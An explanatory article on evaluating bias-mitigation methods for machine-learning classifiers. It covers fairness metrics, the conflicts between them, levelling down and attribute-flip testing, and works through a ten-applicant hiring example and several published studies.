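# Evaluating bias mitigation in classifiers beyond accuracy and demographic parity

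## Classifiers, protected attributes and the methods that reduce bias

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, usually two, such as loan applications to grant and loan applications to refuse. Most classifiers learn from records of past decisions or outcomes. If those records reflect discrimination against women or Black people, a classifier that fits them well will tend to repeat it. Since about 2009 computer scientists have published several hundred bias-mitigation methods, which change a classifier's data, training or outputs to reduce unfairness. Researchers mostly judge these methods by accuracy and by the difference between groups in the rate of favourable decisions. A classifier can do well on both measures and still give a woman a different answer from a man with the same record. Other tests are needed to find out whether a method prevents this.

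### Ten job applicants

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, use an example of ten job applicants, five men and five women. Each record gives the applicant's sex, ethnicity, highest degree and type of job, along with a label, the outcome that the classifier learns to predict. Here the label is whether the employer accepted the applicant. The employer accepted four of the men and two of the women. Sex is the protected attribute, meaning a characteristic, like race or age, on which decisions should not discriminate. The parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, here 80% minus 40%, or 40 percentage points. When the gap is zero, the decisions satisfy demographic parity.

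Kamiran and Calders trained a simple statistical model on these records to estimate each applicant's probability of acceptance. The men's scores are 98%, 98%, 89%, 69% and 30%, and the women's are 93%, 76%, 40%, 2% and 2%. A threshold turns these scores into decisions. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier reproduces all ten recorded outcomes, so its parity gap is 40 points, the same as the employer's. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the labels, which here are the employer's decisions, whether or not they were fair. The classifier's accuracy is 100%, but this overstates its performance because it was trained on the same records.

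### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Deleting the sex column, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, often fails to remove bias because other features, called proxies, carry information about the protected attribute. Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Mitigation Methods*, give the example of years of experience, which would track age in a hiring system. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, use the term "redundant encodings" for the ways of predicting a protected attribute from the remaining features. Several features that are each weakly related to the attribute can together predict it.

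Kamiran and Calders found that deleting the protected attribute can do little to reduce the parity gap. They trained decision trees, classifiers that apply a series of yes-or-no tests, with and without the attribute. On a US census dataset, the gap between men and women was 16.48 points with the sex column and 16.65 points without it. One reason is that another column records whether the person is a husband or a wife. On the 2001 Dutch census, deletion roughly halved the gap, from 34.91 to 17.92 points. Also deleting the columns that correlate most with sex shrinks the gap further but lowers accuracy.

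Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, measure how strongly other features act as proxies for a protected attribute. They train a model to predict the attribute from those features and calculate its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates in the two groups. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower rate means stronger proxies. They link this rate to a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which a selection process is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the other's. If a classifier breaks this 80% rule while selecting a share β of the disadvantaged group, a model can predict the protected attribute from the same features with a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8.

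The result holds because decisions that differ by group give information about group membership. Among the ten applicants, women's selection rate is half of men's, which breaks the 80% rule, and β is 0.4, so the bound is 45%. Guessing "man" for everyone accepted and "woman" for everyone refused is wrong about one man in five and two women in five, a balanced error rate of 30%, well below the bound. It follows that if no model can predict sex from the features with a balanced error rate as low as the bound, no classifier that uses only those features can break the 80% rule. This guarantee weakens as β shrinks, because the bound approaches 50%, the error rate of guessing at random.

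### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law distinguishes two wrongs that are both called "bias". Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group, as when an employer demands a higher test score from women than from men. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule burdens one group more than another without justification. Feldman and colleagues trace disparate impact to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that hired on the basis of intelligence tests and high school diplomas. Both requirements correlated strongly with race, and the ruling did not depend on the company having used race explicitly. As Feldman and colleagues describe the doctrine, unequal results are not illegal in themselves, because an employer can argue that the requirement is a business necessity.

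Deleting the sex column removes the plainest form of disparate treatment but may leave disparate impact untouched. Many bias-mitigation methods can introduce disparate treatment because they reduce disparate impact by using group membership, sometimes at the moment of decision. The same classifier can therefore pass one test and fail another. The parity gap measures differences in outcomes between groups, while changing the sex on one person's record tests whether the classifier's output for that person changes.

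### Methods that change the data

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications and groups their methods by when they intervene. It found 123 publications with methods that act before training, 212 during training and 56 afterwards. Some publications combine several types.

Reweighing leaves the records unchanged but gives some of them more weight in training. Each combination of sex and outcome gets a weight equal to the frequency it would have if the two were unrelated, divided by its actual frequency. Half of the ten applicants are women and 60% of all applicants got the job, so accepted women would make up 30% of the records if sex and outcome were unrelated. They actually make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. The same calculation gives rejected women a weight of 0.67, accepted men 0.75 and rejected men 2. With these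 weights, both groups have an acceptance rate of 60%, and a mistake about an accepted woman counts twice as much during training as a mistake about an accepted man.

Massaging changes the labels. Kamiran and Calders rank the rejected women from the highest score down and the accepted men from the lowest score up, then swap labels in pairs until the gap in the data is gone. The number of pairs is the gap times the number of women times the number of men, divided by the total number of people, which here is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. The rejected woman with a score of 40% is relabeled as accepted, and the accepted man with 69% is relabeled as rejected. Choosing borderline cases limits the loss of accuracy. The same idea works by duplicating some borderline records and dropping others instead of changing labels. When Kamiran and Calders did this with census data, a decision tree's parity gap fell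 from 16.48 to 3.32 points and its accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%.

Feldman and colleagues' disparate impact remover changes the features but not the labels. It shifts the values of a feature until both groups have similar distributions, while keeping everyone's rank within their own group. After a full repair, a woman who scored higher than 90% of women on a test has the same value as a man who scored higher than 90% of men. Repairing a new applicant's score requires knowing the applicant's sex.

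Learned fair representations go further and replace the whole record with a new set of numbers. An optimisation procedure chooses these numbers to balance two conflicting aims, revealing as little as possible about the protected attribute and keeping as much as possible of the remaining information. A classifier then learns from the new numbers alone.

### Methods that change the training

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier to make a quantity called the loss, a measure of its prediction errors, as small as possible. The simplest change is to add a parity penalty:

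total loss = prediction loss + λ × parity penalty

The penalty grows with the difference between the groups, such as the difference between their average scores. The setting λ is the mitigation strength. When λ is zero, the result is an ordinary classifier. As λ rises, training trades more accuracy for a smaller difference.

Constrained optimisation limits the gap between groups instead of penalising it. The developer sets the largest acceptable gap, say two percentage points, and the procedure looks for the most accurate classifier within that limit. A widely used version, exponentiated gradient reduction, trains a series of classifiers by ordinary methods, changing the weights on the records each time to reduce any group difference that still exceeds the limit. The result is a random mixture of these classifiers.

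Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. The predictor learns to predict the label, and the adversary learns to guess the protected attribute from the predictor's score. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), each update of the predictor has three parts. The first reduces prediction error, the second removes any part of that change that would help the adversary, and the third increases the adversary's error. If a capable adversary guesses no better with the score than without it, the score carries no information about the group and demographic parity holds.

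A toy experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how training for demographic parity can change a classifier's use of a protected attribute. They simulated people in two groups, coded r = 0 and r = 1, with a measurement u that is on average one unit higher in group 1. After ordinary training, the score rose with 0.7u + 0.7r, so membership of group 1 counted in a person's favour. After training for demographic parity, the formula was 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The classifier still used the protected attribute, but now to subtract group 1's average advantage, which closes the gap between the groups but gives different scores to two people from different groups with the same measurement.

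Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on the US census data to aim for equalized odds. This condition requires the share of favourable decisions to be the same in every group, both among people whose label is positive (the true-positive rate) and among people whose label is negative (the false-positive rate). For this target, they gave the adversary the true label too. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates for men and women became close, partly because the model did worse for men. The share of high-earning men it missed rose from 36.7% to 43.5%, while the share of high-earning women it missed barely changed, from 44.9% to 44.6%.

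### Methods that change the decisions

The remaining methods adjust the output of a finished classifier. The most direct one is to set a different threshold for each group. With a threshold of 40% for the women and 80% for the men, three of the five applicants in each group get a yes and the parity gap is zero. This changes the decisions for the same two people whose labels massaging swapped, so the woman with 40% gets the job and the man with 69% does not. Accuracy against the recorded labels drops from 100% to 80%. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) proves that this kind of rule is the most accurate one possible under several group-fairness constraints.

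Reject-option classification changes decisions only within a band of scores around the threshold, where the classifier is least certain. Members of the disadvantaged group in this band get the favourable decision, and everyone else in it gets the unfavourable one. For the ten applicants, a band from 30% to 70% again changes the decisions about the woman with 40% and the man with 69%.

Equalized-odds post-processing, from Hardt and colleagues, needs only the original yes-or-no decision and the person's group. For each group, it sets the probability of a final yes after an original yes and after an original no. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds the four probabilities that equalise both error rates across the groups with the fewest wrong decisions. Some people's final decisions may therefore depend on chance. The method would leave the ten applicants' decisions and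 the 40-point parity gap unchanged, because a classifier that matches every label already has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero in both groups.

These adjustments all use the protected attribute when making decisions, which is disparate treatment in the ordinary sense, however a court might judge their purpose. Kamiran and Calders ruled this out for their own methods, which use sex only during training, and treated group-specific thresholds as a theoretical upper limit for comparison. A classifier trained on reweighted or relabelled records can still favour or penalise people through proxies for sex, even if it does not use sex when making decisions.

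### The datasets behind most results

Four datasets recur throughout this literature.

- **Adult** is the US census dataset in the results above. It holds 48,842 records from 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Hort and colleagues cite work showing that the measured fairness of a classifier, and of the mitigation methods, depends on where one draws that income line.
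- **COMPAS** contains records of US criminal defendants, the risk scores that a commercial tool gave them, and whether they reoffended. Critics object to its use as a generic benchmark without regard to how criminal justice works. Researchers also simplify it in different ways: some compare "Caucasian" defendants with everyone else, others Black defendants with everyone else.
- **German Credit** classes loan applicants as good or bad risks. It has only 1,000 records, so a handful of decisions can move a measured gap noticeably.
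- **CelebA** is a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling", "attractive" and "male". Celebrities are not a cross-section of any population, and several of the labels are matters of taste.

### How researchers usually evaluate a method

Hort and colleagues found experiments in 324 of the 341 publications they surveyed. Of these, 77% used the Adult dataset, 51% used COMPAS and 30% used German Credit. The average was 2.7 datasets per publication. The survey covers tabular data, so it has no figures for CelebA. In 70% of publications, researchers tested their method on only one type of classifier. The most common baseline was the same classifier without mitigation, which is a weak comparison. Among publications proposing methods that change the data, 44% did not compare them with any other bias-mitigation method.

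The choice of fairness measures was narrower still. The survey counted 109 metrics, but the average publication used two and 45% used only one. The parity gap was the most common, used in 136 publications, followed by equal opportunity, which compares only true-positive rates, in about 90. Few publications tested how classifiers treat individuals. Seven checked whether a decision changes when only the protected attribute changes. Four used counterfactual fairness, which tests whether the decision would be the same if the protected attribute had been different and everything it causes had changed too. Another nine tried to predict the protected attribute from a model's internal representation.

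The survey's searches ended in July 2022, and evidence from 2025 suggests that researchers' habits have changed only a little since. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers often compare new methods with a small, established set of older ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019. It also found that the documentation of five software toolkits had no uniform way of stating even basic facts about a method, such as its definition of fairness or the models it works with.

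In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) applied exponentiated gradient reduction to four types of model on three datasets, including COMPAS. Besides several measures of predictive performance and one group metric (the largest difference in equalized odds), they reported how mitigation changed which features mattered most to each model's predictions. Their results also show why accuracy and a group metric are a weak test of mitigation. On a dataset for predicting urinary tract infections in young children, the difference in equalized odds between Black and other children fell from between 0.29 and 0.54, depending on the model, to between 0.03 and 0.16. But the share of infections that the neural network detected also fell, from 53% to 1.4%. A model that almost never predicts an infection has nearly the same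 error rates in every group, and its accuracy was still 64% because nearly two thirds of the children had no infection.

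## What demographic parity measures and what it hides

The parity gap is a group metric, a measure that compares a rate in one group with the same rate in another. Let P(yes | woman) stand for the share of women who get a favourable decision. Researchers measure departures from demographic parity either by subtracting one group's rate from the other's or by dividing one by the other:

parity gap = P(yes | man) − P(yes | woman)

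disparate impact ratio = P(yes | woman) / P(yes | man)

For the ten applicants, the ratio is 0.5. Demographic parity requires a ratio of 1, and the 80% rule requires at least 0.8. The difference and the ratio can give very different impressions when a classifier selects few people. If 2% of men and 1% of women get a job, the difference is only one percentage point, but a man's chances are twice a woman's.

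Equal opportunity and equalized odds also take the labels into account:

equal opportunity: P(yes | woman, positive label) = P(yes | man, positive label)

equalized odds: the same equation, and also P(yes | woman, negative label) = P(yes | man, negative label)

Hardt and colleagues proposed these two conditions because they saw two faults in demographic parity. An employer can satisfy parity by hiring the same proportion of men and women, even if the men hired are qualified and the women are not. This may happen unintentionally if the classifier learned from too few women's records. Parity also rules out a perfect classifier whenever positive labels are more common in one group, whereas equalized odds always allows one.

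That is an advantage only if the labels are right. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, match each metric to the situations it suits. Demographic parity suits hiring or lending, where past decisions are probably prejudiced and nobody agrees on what the correct decisions would have been. Equal opportunity suits cancer screening, where the correct diagnosis eventually becomes known and a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm. Equalized odds suits decisions such as risky surgery, where both kinds of error do serious harm.

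### Why the conditions conflict

A group's base rate, b, is the share of its members with a positive label. The share that a classifier selects depends on the base rate, the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR):

selection rate = TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)

Under equalized odds both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives:

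parity gap = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates

The ten applicants' base rates are 0.8 for men and 0.4 for women. A classifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 in both groups would have a parity gap of 32 points. When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, and in the second case the decisions are unrelated to the labels. Equal opportunity, which only requires equal TPRs, is compatible with parity, but the FPRs then have to differ.

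A similar conflict involves calibration, which requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. For example, 70% of the men with a score of 70% have a positive label, and so do 70% of the women with that score. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) points out that calibrated scores cannot have the same average in two groups with different base rates, because a group's average calibrated score equals its base rate. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) shows that, for decisions, error rates and reliability cannot both be equal across groups if base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. If both groups had a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a yes would be correct for 97% of the men who received one but only 86% of the women.

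This conflict became prominent through COMPAS, whose makers and critics used different metrics. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) partly resolves it by requiring the scores to be calibrated and the decisions based on them to have equal error rates, and applies the method to COMPAS. The arithmetic constraint remains, so a favourable decision is still more reliable for one group than for the other.

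### What the parity gap catches

Despite these faults, the parity gap has practical advantages. Anyone who knows the decisions and people's group membership can calculate it, without trustworthy labels, access to the classifier or a theory of how sex affects the other features. It also detects exclusion through proxies. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that hires only people taller than 180 cm. Replacing "female" with "male" on a 170 cm applicant's form would not change the decision, but the difference between men's and women's hiring rates would be obvious.

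EU law treats such a rule as indirect discrimination, roughly the counterpart of disparate impact. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues explain that an employer can defend the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that less harmful means would not achieve that aim. A large gap is therefore a reason to ask for a justification, but whether the justification is good enough depends on facts the metric doesn't measure. Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept group metrics as a warning sign, but they object to using them to choose which classifier to deploy, because developers can then reach the target in ways that help nobody.

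### Different decisions with the same gap

The ten applicants show how much a parity gap of zero leaves open. There are at least three ways to reach it by changing two of the original decisions:

| Men accepted | Women accepted | Parity gap | Accuracy | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 40 points | 100% | Nobody (original decisions) |
| 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 | 80% | One man loses, one woman gains |
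| 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 | 80% | Two men lose |
| 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 80% | Two women gain |

An evaluation that reported only accuracy and the parity gap would rate the last three rows as equally good, although the employer would hire six, four or eight people depending on the row. Such an evaluation can also hide who is hired. In the second row, the additional woman could be the one with a score of 40% or one of the two with 2%. Accuracy is 80% either way because the employer had turned down all three.

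### Rankings within groups

Goethals, Calders and Martens (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy-Fairness*, found the same problems in real mitigation methods. They used five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, the 2001 Dutch census, a survey of US law students (predicting whether a student will pass the bar exam) and the records of 649 pupils at two Portuguese schools (predicting whether a pupil will score above average in mathematics). They trained a small neural network on each dataset and applied seven mitigation methods with default settings. Six appeared in the previous section. The seventh, the meta fair classifier, takes a fairness metric as input and trains a classifier to suit it.

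Besides the usual metrics, they measured how well each network ranked people. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive label scores higher than a randomly chosen person with a negative one. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. These are the results for Adult, with the parity gap written as women's rate minus men's:

| Method | Parity gap | Accuracy | People selected | AUC, women | AUC, men |
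|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | −0.26 | 0.806 | 24.7% | 0.811 | 0.826 |
| Learned fair representations | −0.005 | 0.766 | 0.5% | 0.501 | 0.508 |
| Disparate impact remover | −0.164 | 0.825 | 17.4% | 0.824 | 0.835 |
| Adversarial debiasing | −0.09 | 0.82 | 16.1% | 0.834 | 0.843 |
| Meta fair classifier | −0.139 | 0.81 | 17.8% | 0.789 | 0.816 |
| Reject-option classification | −0.055 | 0.728 | 39.3% | 0.811 | 0.826 |
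| Equalized-odds post-processing | −0.046 | 0.77 | 15.1% | 0.811 | 0.826 |
| Group-specific thresholds | −0.005 | 0.793 | 16.7% | 0.811 | 0.826 |

Learned fair representations and group-specific thresholds have the same parity gap, and their accuracies are less than three points apart. But learned fair representations selected only 0.5% of people and ranked everyone almost at random within each sex. That method's accuracy is unimpressive. In the Adult dataset, 23.9% of people have high incomes, so a classifier that refused everybody would be right 76.1% of the time.

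Even the fairness result is doubtful. The gap shrank because the classifier selected hardly anyone. The remaining gap is as large as the overall selection rate, so men's selection rate must have been more than twice women's. The scores also still depended on sex. The AUC across both sexes together was 0.623. A ranking that is random within each sex can reach that figure only by tending to place men, who more often have high incomes, above women.

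On COMPAS the same method widened the gap from −0.376 to −0.866, which means that at least 86% of the other defendants and at most 14% of the Black defendants received the favourable prediction. Goethals and colleagues did not tune the networks or the methods, and they say their results should not be used to rank methods. Careful tuning might well have avoided the worst failures. They criticise the evaluation because someone who looked only at the gap and the accuracy on Adult could have mistaken the method's failure there for a success.

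Kendall's tau, computed on rankings before and after mitigation, measures how far each method reorders people. It is the share of pairs whose order stayed the same minus the share whose order changed, so it is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On Adult, tau was 0.002 among women and 0.034 among men for learned fair representations, and 0.780 and 0.812 for adversarial debiasing. The disparate impact remover is designed to keep ranks within groups, but its tau on Adult was only 0.726 among women and 0.761 among men, compared with 0.991 for both on the Dutch census. Retraining a neural network reorders people somewhat even without mitigation, so the smaller changes may be partly noise.

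The strangest figure is −0.758, for the meta fair classifier on the law student data. Its AUC was 0.122, so reversing its ranking would have given an AUC of 0.878. This looks more like a reversed label than an effect of the bias mitigation.

For the three methods that adjust finished decisions, tau is always 1 because they don't change the scores. They can still fail to select the best candidates. Equalized-odds post-processing, for example, picks at random among the people whose decisions it could change, so a woman with a score of 2% is as likely to gain from it as one with a score of 40%.

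Whether reordering people within a group is a fault depends on how one thinks bias works. *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (2024) proves that, under certain fairness assumptions, bias shifts people's scores without changing their order within a group. A method that changes this order conflicts with at least one of those assumptions. Reordering could still be right if bias harms some members of a group more than others, for example if an employer discriminated against mothers but not against other women. The new order should then reflect that difference, which a random order would not do.

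### Ranking first, selecting second

Goethals and colleagues propose splitting the task between the developer and the decision-maker. The developer first looks for the most accurate ranking within each group, by collecting more data, training separate models or using a mitigation method if it raises that group's AUC. The decision-maker then selects the highest-ranked people from each group, taking as many from each as the chosen fairness metric and the available capacity allow. A college that wants demographic parity and has room for 10% of its applicants would admit the top 10% of each group.

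On the Dutch census data, the meta fair classifier seemed far worse than the unmitigated network, with an accuracy of 0.695 against 0.812, but it selected 20.3% of people while the network selected 41.6%. The meta fair classifier ranked people within each sex slightly better. When Goethals and colleagues selected equal shares of men and women from each classifier's rankings, the meta fair classifier was as accurate or slightly more accurate at every selection rate they tried.

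The proposal assumes that the labels are correct. If an employer underrated women, or some women more than others, the "most accurate" ranking would reproduce those judgements. The proposal also requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made. Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that two people who differ only in a protected attribute could get different answers, which may be unlawful in some settings. A decision-maker who is not allowed to use sex in this way, or does not know each person's sex, might have reason to accept a method that ranks people slightly less well.

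### Which people a method affects

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, asked whether mitigation methods with similar scores change the decisions for the same people. They trained a neural network on each of five datasets, applied up to five methods, and adjusted these to make their fairness and accuracy as similar as possible. On each dataset, fewer than 9% of the people whose decision changed under at least one method had it changed under every method. This measure is strict, because a person is excluded from the overlap if even one method leaves their decision unchanged. Accuracy was also only loosely matched, ranging from 77% to 83% on the Adult dataset.

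When each method was run ten times on Adult, adversarial debiasing changed 11.6% of decisions in an average run, but only 4.2% of people had their decision changed in every run. For exponentiated gradient reduction, the figures were 18.9% and 0.06%. Some of that instability is by design, because the method's decisions are partly random. Group-specific thresholds were much more stable, at 8.6% and 8.5%. With the less stable methods, whether a particular applicant gains or loses can depend on the random numbers used in training.

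On the Adult dataset, about 37% of the changes made by exponentiated gradient reduction worked against parity, either giving men a positive prediction or taking one from women. Parity for the whole population also hid large differences by age. Each method brought the ratio between the sexes' selection rates to at least 0.9 overall, but the ratio was generally below 0.5 among people under 26.

Krco and colleagues also reported each group's selection rate, which shows how a method reached parity. Without mitigation, their network selected 27.9% of men and 8.8% of women in the Adult dataset. Learned fair representations brought both rates to between 17% and 18%. Reject-option classification cut the men's rate to 9.3% and left the women's at 8.8%, so its only effect was to reject borderline men. The same happened on the Dutch census, where the men's rate fell from 65.3% to 30.7% and the women's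 stayed at 29.8%.

In Goethals and colleagues' experiment, reject-option classification raised the share of people selected in the Adult dataset from 24.7% to 39.3%. The same method can therefore narrow the gap on the same dataset by either rejecting or accepting many more people, depending on the implementation and its settings.

### Levelling down

Philosophers use the term levelling down for reaching equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developers can reclassify borderline Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when further false alarms become unacceptable, the developers can still close it by reclassifying some white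 patients as low-risk. The program then satisfies equal opportunity, but more white patients have an undetected cancer and no Black patient is better off.

Levelling down can happen because demographic parity constrains only the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, not their level. A classifier that rejects everyone satisfies it, and so does one that accepts everyone. Developers usually choose the most accurate classifier that satisfies parity, and that choice determines the level. The changes that reduce accuracy least are to borderline decisions, which exist in both groups.

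If the ten applicants' scores are treated as probabilities, accepting the woman with 40% instead of the man with 69% adds 0.58 expected errors. Accepting two more women adds 1.16, because one of them has a score of only 2%. Turning down two men also adds 1.16. Maximising accuracy therefore favours the swap, in which one group gains and the other loses.

Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran sample code from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Exponentiated gradient reduction on Adult and reweighing on German Credit both raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate and lowered the advantaged group's. The researchers suggest requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. On Adult, setting the minimum at men's rate raised women's rate to match without lowering men's, but it reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did. A lower minimum,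 set at the rate women get under ordinary parity, reduced accuracy less than parity did.

This remedy needs more favourable decisions. A hospital may be able to follow up more patients, but an employer with six vacancies cannot hire eight people, so a woman can gain a place only if a man loses one. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such losses when the losses remove an unfair advantage in competition for scarce goods. They also discuss temporary levelling down as a form of protest. For example, Benton County in Oregon, facing a lawsuit over its plan to license same-sex marriages, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had ruled. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise fairness research because developers rarely give any such reason for levelling down, and because reporting only the difference between groups conceals which group's rate changed.

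Fixing the total number of places can prevent levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated an advertising platform that had to show high-stakes adverts to equal shares of men and women. When competition from other advertisers differed enough between the sexes, the platform's best solution was to show fewer of these adverts to men and no more to women. Requiring the platform to show the same total number of these adverts as before ensured that at least one group benefited.

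Meta's system for delivering adverts more evenly, which it introduced under a legal settlement, has no such requirement. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), the system improved the metrics named in the settlement but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw adverts for opportunities.

Accuracy can also fall for everyone. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) applied group-specific thresholds to four prediction tasks based on US census data, aiming for equalized odds. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points both in the whole population and in the race-sex group with the lowest accuracy. A careful auditor would have rejected most of these classifiers, because accuracy stayed within one point of the unmitigated classifier's in only 1.7% of the cases in which the method narrowed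 a race or sex gap.

### Is mitigation a zero-sum game?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) made the largest count of which groups gain and lose, in *Software Fairness Dilemma*. They tested eight methods: adversarial debiasing, reweighing, equalized-odds post-processing and five newer ones. They used five datasets and four types of classifier to create 44 tasks, 32 with one protected attribute and 12 with two. They ran each method 20 times on each task and counted only statistically significant changes.

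Applying eight methods to the 32 simpler tasks gave 256 cases. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose in 164 and fell in 8, while the advantaged group's rose in 19 and fell in 133. True-positive rates changed similarly. On the tasks with two attributes, where seven of the methods applied, the selection rate of the least advantaged of the four groups rose in 57 of 84 cases and fell in 4.

Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern and contrast it with earlier studies of image and language tasks, in which mitigation lowered performance for all groups or harmed the best-off without helping the worst-off. One explanation they consider is that large image models fit their training data almost perfectly, so any fairness they learn does not carry over to new data. The classifiers in this study still made errors on 9% of the training data, and the groups' gains and losses on new data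 were similar to those on the training data.

The average gains and losses do not always cancel out, so "zero-sum" is not an accurate description. Reweighing lowered the advantaged group's selection rate from 48.9% to 44.6% and raised the disadvantaged group's from 34.8% to 38.5%, a fairly even exchange. Adversarial debiasing lowered the advantaged group's rate by 2.6 points and raised the disadvantaged group's by only 0.6, which is closer to levelling down. MirrorFair, the newest method in the study, increased the overall selection rate by an average of 2.3 points.

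Chen and colleagues also tested whether the advantaged group has to lose. They first kept its decisions unchanged and lowered the disadvantaged group's threshold until the selection rates matched. This was significantly less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of the 32 tasks. They then applied MirrorFair to the disadvantaged group only. Compared with ordinary MirrorFair, the disadvantaged group did equally well in nearly every task, the advantaged group had a higher selection rate in 19, and accuracy was about the same. The share of people selected was only one percentage point higher on average.

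By the parity gap, however, this version was significantly worse than ordinary MirrorFair in 16 tasks and better in one. A developer choosing by that number would prefer ordinary MirrorFair, which takes favourable decisions away from the advantaged group even where the other group gains nothing. The other version has a drawback that no group metric measures. It adjusts the decisions of only one group, so a man and a woman with identical records can get different decisions.

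## Changing only the protected attribute

The attribute-flip test looks for such cases directly. An auditor changes only the protected attribute in a person's record, runs the classifier on both versions and compares the decisions. If the decisions differ, researchers call the record an individual discriminatory instance. The flip rate is the share of records whose decision changes. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced this measure as the "causal discrimination score". "Causal" here refers only to the effect of the classifier's input on its output. The test doesn't change a person's other features, even those that the attribute may have affected. Google's online course *Fairness* calls this kind of comparison "counterfactual fairness", but researchers usually reserve that term for a test that also changes the affected features.

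Galhotra and colleagues wrote a program, Themis, that estimates the flip rate as follows:

1. Draw a random record from all the records that the classifier could accept as input.
2. Run the classifier on it.
3. Change the protected attribute to each of its other values in turn, and run the classifier again each time.
4. Count the record if any of these changes alters the decision.
5. Repeat until the margin of error is small enough.

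The margin of error is z × √(p(1 − p)/r), where p is the flip rate so far, r is the number of records tested and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To measure a flip rate of 8% to within one percentage point, Themis needs about 2,800 records. Step 4 counts a record as a flip if even one decision changes, so attributes with many values have more chances to produce a flip. For the same reason, testing sex and race together can never give a lower rate than testing sex alone. The test requires only the ability to run the classifier, so it can be used without labels or a list of proxies.

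Changing only the protected attribute can be ambiguous when a dataset combines it with another attribute. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) trained a logistic regression, which scores people by a weighted sum of their features, on German Credit. That dataset records sex and marital status in a single column, with separate values for married and divorced men but only one for married and divorced women. The weights were −0.04 for married men, −0.14 for divorced men and −0.08 for the women. Changing a woman's value to the one for married men therefore raises her score slightly, while changing it to the one for divorced men lowers it. The classifier failed the flip test although its true-positive rate was 86% for both sexes.

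### Which records to test

The flip rate depends on the records an auditor chooses. Themis treats every possible combination of features as equally likely, unlike in any real group of applicants. Testing every combination is impractical because the datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 quadrillion records. A random sample can miss the region where the flips are. In *FairLay-ML* (2023), Themis tested 50,000 random records on each of 72 models and found no flips in 50 of the models, sometimes even when the training data contained flips.

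Randomly generated records can also produce flips for people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. These flips show that the classifier uses the protected attribute, but not how many real applicants this affects. Auditors need real records to measure that, and *Fairness Invariants* (2026) starts from such records.

Changing only the protected attribute can make even a real record unrealistic. In the Adult dataset, changing only the sex column turns a husband into a female husband. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) raises the same objection to changing an applicant's race but not their zip code, because the new combination may be rare or absent in a segregated city. A classifier has little or no training data for such people, so its decisions about them may be arbitrary. *Fairness Invariants* also updates some dependent features, which makes the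 record more plausible but means that the protected attribute is no longer the only change.

### Scores and decisions

An auditor can compare the classifier's scores or its final decisions. Suppose a classifier scores women 15 points lower than otherwise identical men, and the ten applicants' scores already include this penalty. Flipping sex changes all ten scores, but with a threshold of 50% it changes only one decision. The woman with 40% would have 55% as a man and get the job. The man with 69% would drop to 54% as a woman and still get the job. If the penalty were 20 points, he would drop to 49% and be rejected.

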